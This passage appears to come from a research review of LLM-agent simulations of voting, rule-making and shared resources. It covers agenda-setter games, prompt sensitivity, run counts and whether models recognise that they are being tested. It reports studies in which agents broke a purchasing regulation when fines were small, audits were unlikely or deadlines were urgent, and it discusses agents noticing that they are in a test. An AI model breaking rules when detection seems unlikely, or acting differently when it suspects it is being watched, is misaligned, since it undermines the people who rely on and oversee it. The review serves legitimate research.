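The agenda setter proposed the plan that would give it 77. The representative who would have lost from that plan vetoed it, so the agenda setter got 41. It could have got 57 by proposing the other compromise, which left both of the others better off than the fallback.

This mistake was typical. In 60 games, the representative at risk always requested a plan that would benefit everyone, but the agenda setter offered such a plan only 6 times. Choosing at random would have produced one about half the time. When Ali repeated each game with a count of how many groups would gain under each plan, the number of offers that would benefit everyone rose to 31. Both versions reminded the agenda setter that it needed three yes votes, so the reminder can't explain the improvement.

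The voters, by contrast, made no mistakes that lowered their payoffs. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative facing a loss vetoed each of the other 83. But their task was much easier, because the ballot showed each voter its payoffs from both the offer and the fallback.

The agenda setters had been told to be selfish, but they weren't very good at it. A skilled selfish agenda setter would always offer the compromise that benefited it more. Even with the counts, agenda setters chose that plan 14 times and the requested one 17 times, so they may have picked any plan marked with a three. Under majority rule the same greedy offer would often have succeeded, because the agenda setter and the third representative both gain from it. An agent that doesn't think ahead can therefore still exploit a group if the voting rule requires only two votes.

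### Skill and inclination

An agent that votes honestly may prefer honesty, or it may have failed to notice that a dishonest vote would get it a better result. Researchers need at least two versions of the same vote to distinguish these explanations, one that instructs the agent to win and one that gives it no goal. If the agent finds the dishonest ballot that helps it when told to win, but votes honestly when given no goal, then its honesty can't be explained by an inability to find that ballot.

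None of these experiments made that comparison. Ali's representatives were told to maximize their payoff, and NomicLaw offered points for winning. The same problem affects the vote-buying in Emergence World, where some prompts recommended lobbying, and the tax majorities, whose voters were told to serve their own interests. Ricaud and Galushko's agents had no score to maximize, but they were assigned characters with positions to defend.

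A goal in the prompt doesn't guarantee self-serving behavior either. Two models playing a would-be tyrant approved everything, and most models in NomicLaw's mixed groups gave most of their votes to competitors. Those voters may have been judging the proposals on merit, or they may not have worked out what the scoring rewarded. Researchers could help settle this by asking each agent which vote would earn it the most points, in a separate conversation so that the question couldn't influence the vote.

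Ali's game would be easy to adapt by removing the order to maximize. If the agenda setter still offered the plan that gives it 77 points and makes another group lose 9, it would show an inclination to put its own group first. If it switched to the requested plan, it would show some concern for the others, or at least for reaching an agreement. Adapting the oracle benchmark would require only a fifth prompt, with the same preferences and ballots but no advice about honesty or winning.

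Skill is more likely to change soon. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B are well behind the best current models, and a model that can run code should be able to check 120 possible ballots easily. Results from models that can't manipulate a vote are therefore a poor guide to what more capable models will do.

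## How far the simulations can be trusted

When a game's rewards are known, it is easier to tell whether an agent plays well, but the game is also easier for a model to recognize. A model trained on texts about the tragedy of the commons might rely on that knowledge instead of working out how to manage the particular lake in the simulation. Agents' behavior could also depend on the prompt's wording, the group's size or the choice of model.

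### Can models recognize the experiment?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviews 576 simulations of social behavior from 350 papers. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements, including that the prompt shouldn't steer agents toward the expected result and that agents shouldn't know what the experiment is about. About 91 percent of the simulations failed at least one requirement.

The reviewers gave the simulations' instructions to six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and asked them to name the phenomenon under study. The models named it correctly in 65.2 percent of cases overall. The rate was 91 percent for public goods and shared resources, but only 25 percent for open-ended societies, the category closest to Emergence World. Many papers didn't publish complete prompts, so the 91 percent figure covers only about 19 simulations and the 25 percent figure only about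 8.

The test measures what models can work out when asked. It doesn't show that the agents noticed anything while playing, and many of the original agents ran on older models. Reading the agents' reasoning is a more direct check. In *Trilemma* (2026), a judge model searches its agents' reasoning for signs that an agent thinks it is in a test, such as mentioning a grader or saying that the other characters aren't real. Researchers could do the same with the reasoning behind each vote.

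The review also reports that 50.6 percent of prompts predetermined the outcome, but this overstates what the reviewers measured. They asked the six models whether each prompt contained steering instructions, not whether the result would disappear without them. The share of prompts flagged ranged widely, from 27 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 72 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. For public goods and shared resources, the average was 43 percent. The models also tended to flag personality descriptions that human experts accepted.

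### Results that changed on rerunning

The reviewers reran five published experiments with changes meant to meet their requirements. In one, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias when they heard fake news. With that instruction, 56 percent of agents ended up believing the news, compared with 33 percent without it.

Another experiment tested the theory that friendships and enmities settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends sharing an enemy. When the prompt listed who liked whom, 61 percent of the groups ended up balanced, compared with 34 percent when agents had to infer this from conversation. The reviewers attribute most of the drop to agents no longer recognizing the theory. But the agents also lacked reliable information about one another's relationships, which alone could have lowered the figure.

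One result survived the redesign: in a simulation of a growing social network, a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest. The reviewers had picked five experiments that broke their rules and had complete code available, so this sample can't be used to estimate how often published results would fail. None of the five involved voting or a shared resource.

The reviewers exempt studies that test only how a group of AI agents behaves, not whether people would behave the same way. Many rule-making experiments qualify. It still matters in these experiments whether the agents recognize the game, because an agent may act differently in a familiar textbook game than when it shares a real budget.

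### Memory or response to incentives?

In one coordination experiment, randomly paired agents earned points for choosing the same name, and the whole population eventually settled on one. Barrie and Törnberg argued that the models could have been replaying what they knew from training. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognizing the game doesn't tell an agent which name will win. They also noted that a small group of agents committed to another name could overturn the established one, which shouldn't happen if the others were following the textbook strategy of repeating what works.

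This defense is weaker for shared resources, because the literature's answer, to take less and punish those who don't, is well known. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that memory may be a problem in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. When they asked models about their choices in that game, most of the answers cited published research as the basis. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that simulated groups reproduced the known effect of costly punishment on contributions. That result could come from memory, from responding to the incentives, or both.

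Failures are easier to interpret. Some models emptied GovSim's lake in the first month, although they had almost certainly encountered the tragedy of the commons in training. Researchers can also change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. Niranjani and colleagues did this with their lowest public goods multiplier, and groups with self-made constitutions kept contributing anyway. The models may have done so because they had learned to associate these games with cooperation, although groups without a constitution nearly stopped contributing.

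*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical texts. If those texts end in 1950, they exclude Hardin's essay and Ostrom's field studies. The model's choices would then be better evidence of how it responds to the incentives, but weaker evidence about the models that people use.

### Small changes to the prompt

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the layout of a character description can change how often agents cooperate. Two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, both with prompts describing them as strategic and out to maximize their own payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku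 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed past moves had little effect.

Prompt layout made no apparent difference with DeepSeek but did with the other three models, so testing DeepSeek alone would have missed the effect. An experiment comparing two voting rules on those three could give a misleading answer if the prompts also differed in format.

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) made a more meaningful change to GovSim. They told agents how they felt about one another, how much they trusted each other, or how readily they followed each other's suggestions, and kept the lake and the procedure the same. Each relationship had a score from −1 to 1, and every agent could see all the scores. The table shows how much better three-agent groups did when all the relationships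 were positive than when all were negative, on a 100-point measure that combines survival, catch, equality and overuse.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

Two of Qwen's results, for attitude and influence, are too uncertain to show even the direction of the effect. The large differences elsewhere are less surprising because the prompt also told agents to consider these relationships in all their decisions. An agent that has to act on its hostility toward everyone has an obvious reason not to cooperate.

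In 11 of 12 comparisons, groups whose prompts described every relationship as neutral scored lower than groups with no such statement. A researcher who adds a neutral sentence as a control may therefore change the outcome. The rivalries and alliances written into many simulated towns and legislatures could have much larger effects.

### When a fine becomes a price

Wording can also affect whether agents obey a rule once it is in force. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. In the strictest version of the prompt, a regulation required environmentally certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

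When the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed this version. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent. Breaking the rule was certain to save the company $2,400, and it would pay the fine only if an audit caught it. When the prompt made an audit likely and raised the fine to $7,200, Gemini's compliance returned to 100 percent.

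Other parts of the prompt also mattered, as the researchers found using a softer wording that only mentioned that a regulation existed:

- A manager's general permission to choose any vendor reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine.
- News that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 percent when the fine was small. News that another company had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models.
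- An urgent deadline, combined with a small fine, pushed all twelve models to 9 percent or below. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user requested fully restored compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

Okamoto and colleagues report overall compliance between 43.5 and 89.5 percent, depending on the model. These averages understate how often the models followed the rules. A third of the test conditions stated that using certified vendors wasn't mandatory, so choosing a cheap vendor in those conditions broke no rule.

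The agents in this experiment never voted on the regulation, so the results can't show whether they would have followed a rule of their own more faithfully. The results do suggest a problem for simulations in which rules are only text. A group that adds a small fine to its constitution might weaken the rule it meant to strengthen, and researchers who tested only one wording couldn't tell whether the agents were rejecting the rule or responding to how it was written.

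### Larger groups and mixed groups

Most rule-making experiments involve ten agents or fewer. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 4 to 256 by having models write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in English, some meant to benefit the group and others the agent itself, then turned them into programs. The programs played 20 rounds and received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. They couldn't communicate or make rules.

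Gemini's strategies managed a shared resource well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and group-minded agents. In groups of 64, they reached only half of the possible welfare even when every agent was group-minded. The other two models' group-minded strategies did well at every size, so a test with four agents would have missed this difference between the models.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher earnings. The table shows which models and attitudes the population ended up with.

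| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Part of the decline comes from weaker incentives. The public goods game doubles each contribution, so a contributor gets back half of what it put in when the group has four members but only 3 percent when it has 64. Larger groups are also less likely to consist entirely of group-minded users. If half the population is group-minded, this happens in one in 16 random groups of four but almost never in random groups of 64.

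Large groups may therefore need rules more than small ones, but this experiment doesn't test whether they could agree on any. Its users also copied whatever had the highest payoff, with no loyalty to a model and no penalty for switching.

Groups made up of a single model can also mislead, because strategies that do well among themselves may do poorly against those of other models. In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies held up best when they played only against one another. But in the mixed population with groups of 64, they ended up with 18 percent of users, while selfish GPT strategies had 65 percent.

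Copies of one model can also make a voting rule look unimportant. Suppose each of five agents has an even chance of voting yes. If they vote independently, a bill passes 50 percent of the time under majority rule and 3 percent of the time under unanimity. If they always vote alike, it passes 50 percent of the time under both. Real groups usually fall in between, but the more alike the voters are, the less researchers can learn from an experiment about how many votes a rule should require.

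### Few runs and older models

Many of these experiments ran each version five times. If a group survives all five runs, its true survival rate could still be as low as 48 percent, the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval. If groups using one model survive all five runs and groups using another survive three, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 44 percent of the time. Researchers would need about 58 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in survival from 50 to 75 percent.

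Votes in the same run share a history, so they aren't independent observations. Ye and colleagues treated each run as one observation and used 30 runs per condition. Shen and colleagues had only five, but they calculated their uncertainty from whole runs, so they could tell that two of Qwen's results were inconclusive.

None of the rule-making experiments used a leading model of December 2026. The nearest evidence on stronger models comes from Paliskara and colleagues' office tasks with Claude Opus 5, where the researchers, not the agents, wrote the rules. Newer models will probably make fewer coding mistakes like those in the fishery's emergency law.

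It is harder to predict whether newer models would govern themselves better. Okamoto and colleagues found that benchmark scores didn't predict which models followed the purchasing rule. Newer models may also be better at recognizing experiments. In a pilot for *The PIMMUR Principles*, older models identified the experiment's purpose in 50.8 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 percent for newer models in the full review. The pilot covered only 39 papers, though, so some of the increase may come from the choice of papers.

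### What an experiment can still establish

A researcher who changes only one feature can learn what that feature does in that simulation, with that model. Rehm's fixed ballots, which changed only who would be removed, are a good example. Recognition is less of a problem in such a comparison because the model can recognize the game in both versions, although the change itself might reveal what the researcher expects.

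In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues had three agents debate test questions and told them to either follow or resist one another's recommendations. The effect varied in size but kept the same direction across three differently worded versions of the prompt: agents told to follow reached agreement more often than agents told to resist, by 32, 40 and 43 percentage points.

Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. A study that only suggests a possibility needs some evidence that the result isn't peculiar to one prompt or model. An explanation of why something happened needs more evidence, and advice on real policy needs the most. They don't expect every study to test everything, but a claim about agents in general needs tests on several families of models. It's reasonable to test the most plausible alternative explanations first.

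Claims about an agent's motives need evidence beyond a convincing conversation. *Mind or Message?* (2026) points out that a negotiation can read the same whether or not the agents have understood what their partners want. It tests understanding with pairs of questions that differ in only one detail of the evidence. A similar check could show whether an agent that talks about fairness notices who would lose from a rule.

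Claims about people also need human data. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that people may treat simulations as guides to policy when researchers have checked only whether the agents' text is plausible.

A single run can be enough to prove that a failure is possible, as with the fishery law whose text described a lottery that its code didn't contain. That finding holds regardless of how often the failure happens or whether people would do the same, and anyone planning to let agents write binding rules can test for it. Seeing no failures is much weaker evidence, because a failure that doesn't appear in five runs could still occur in about half of all runs.
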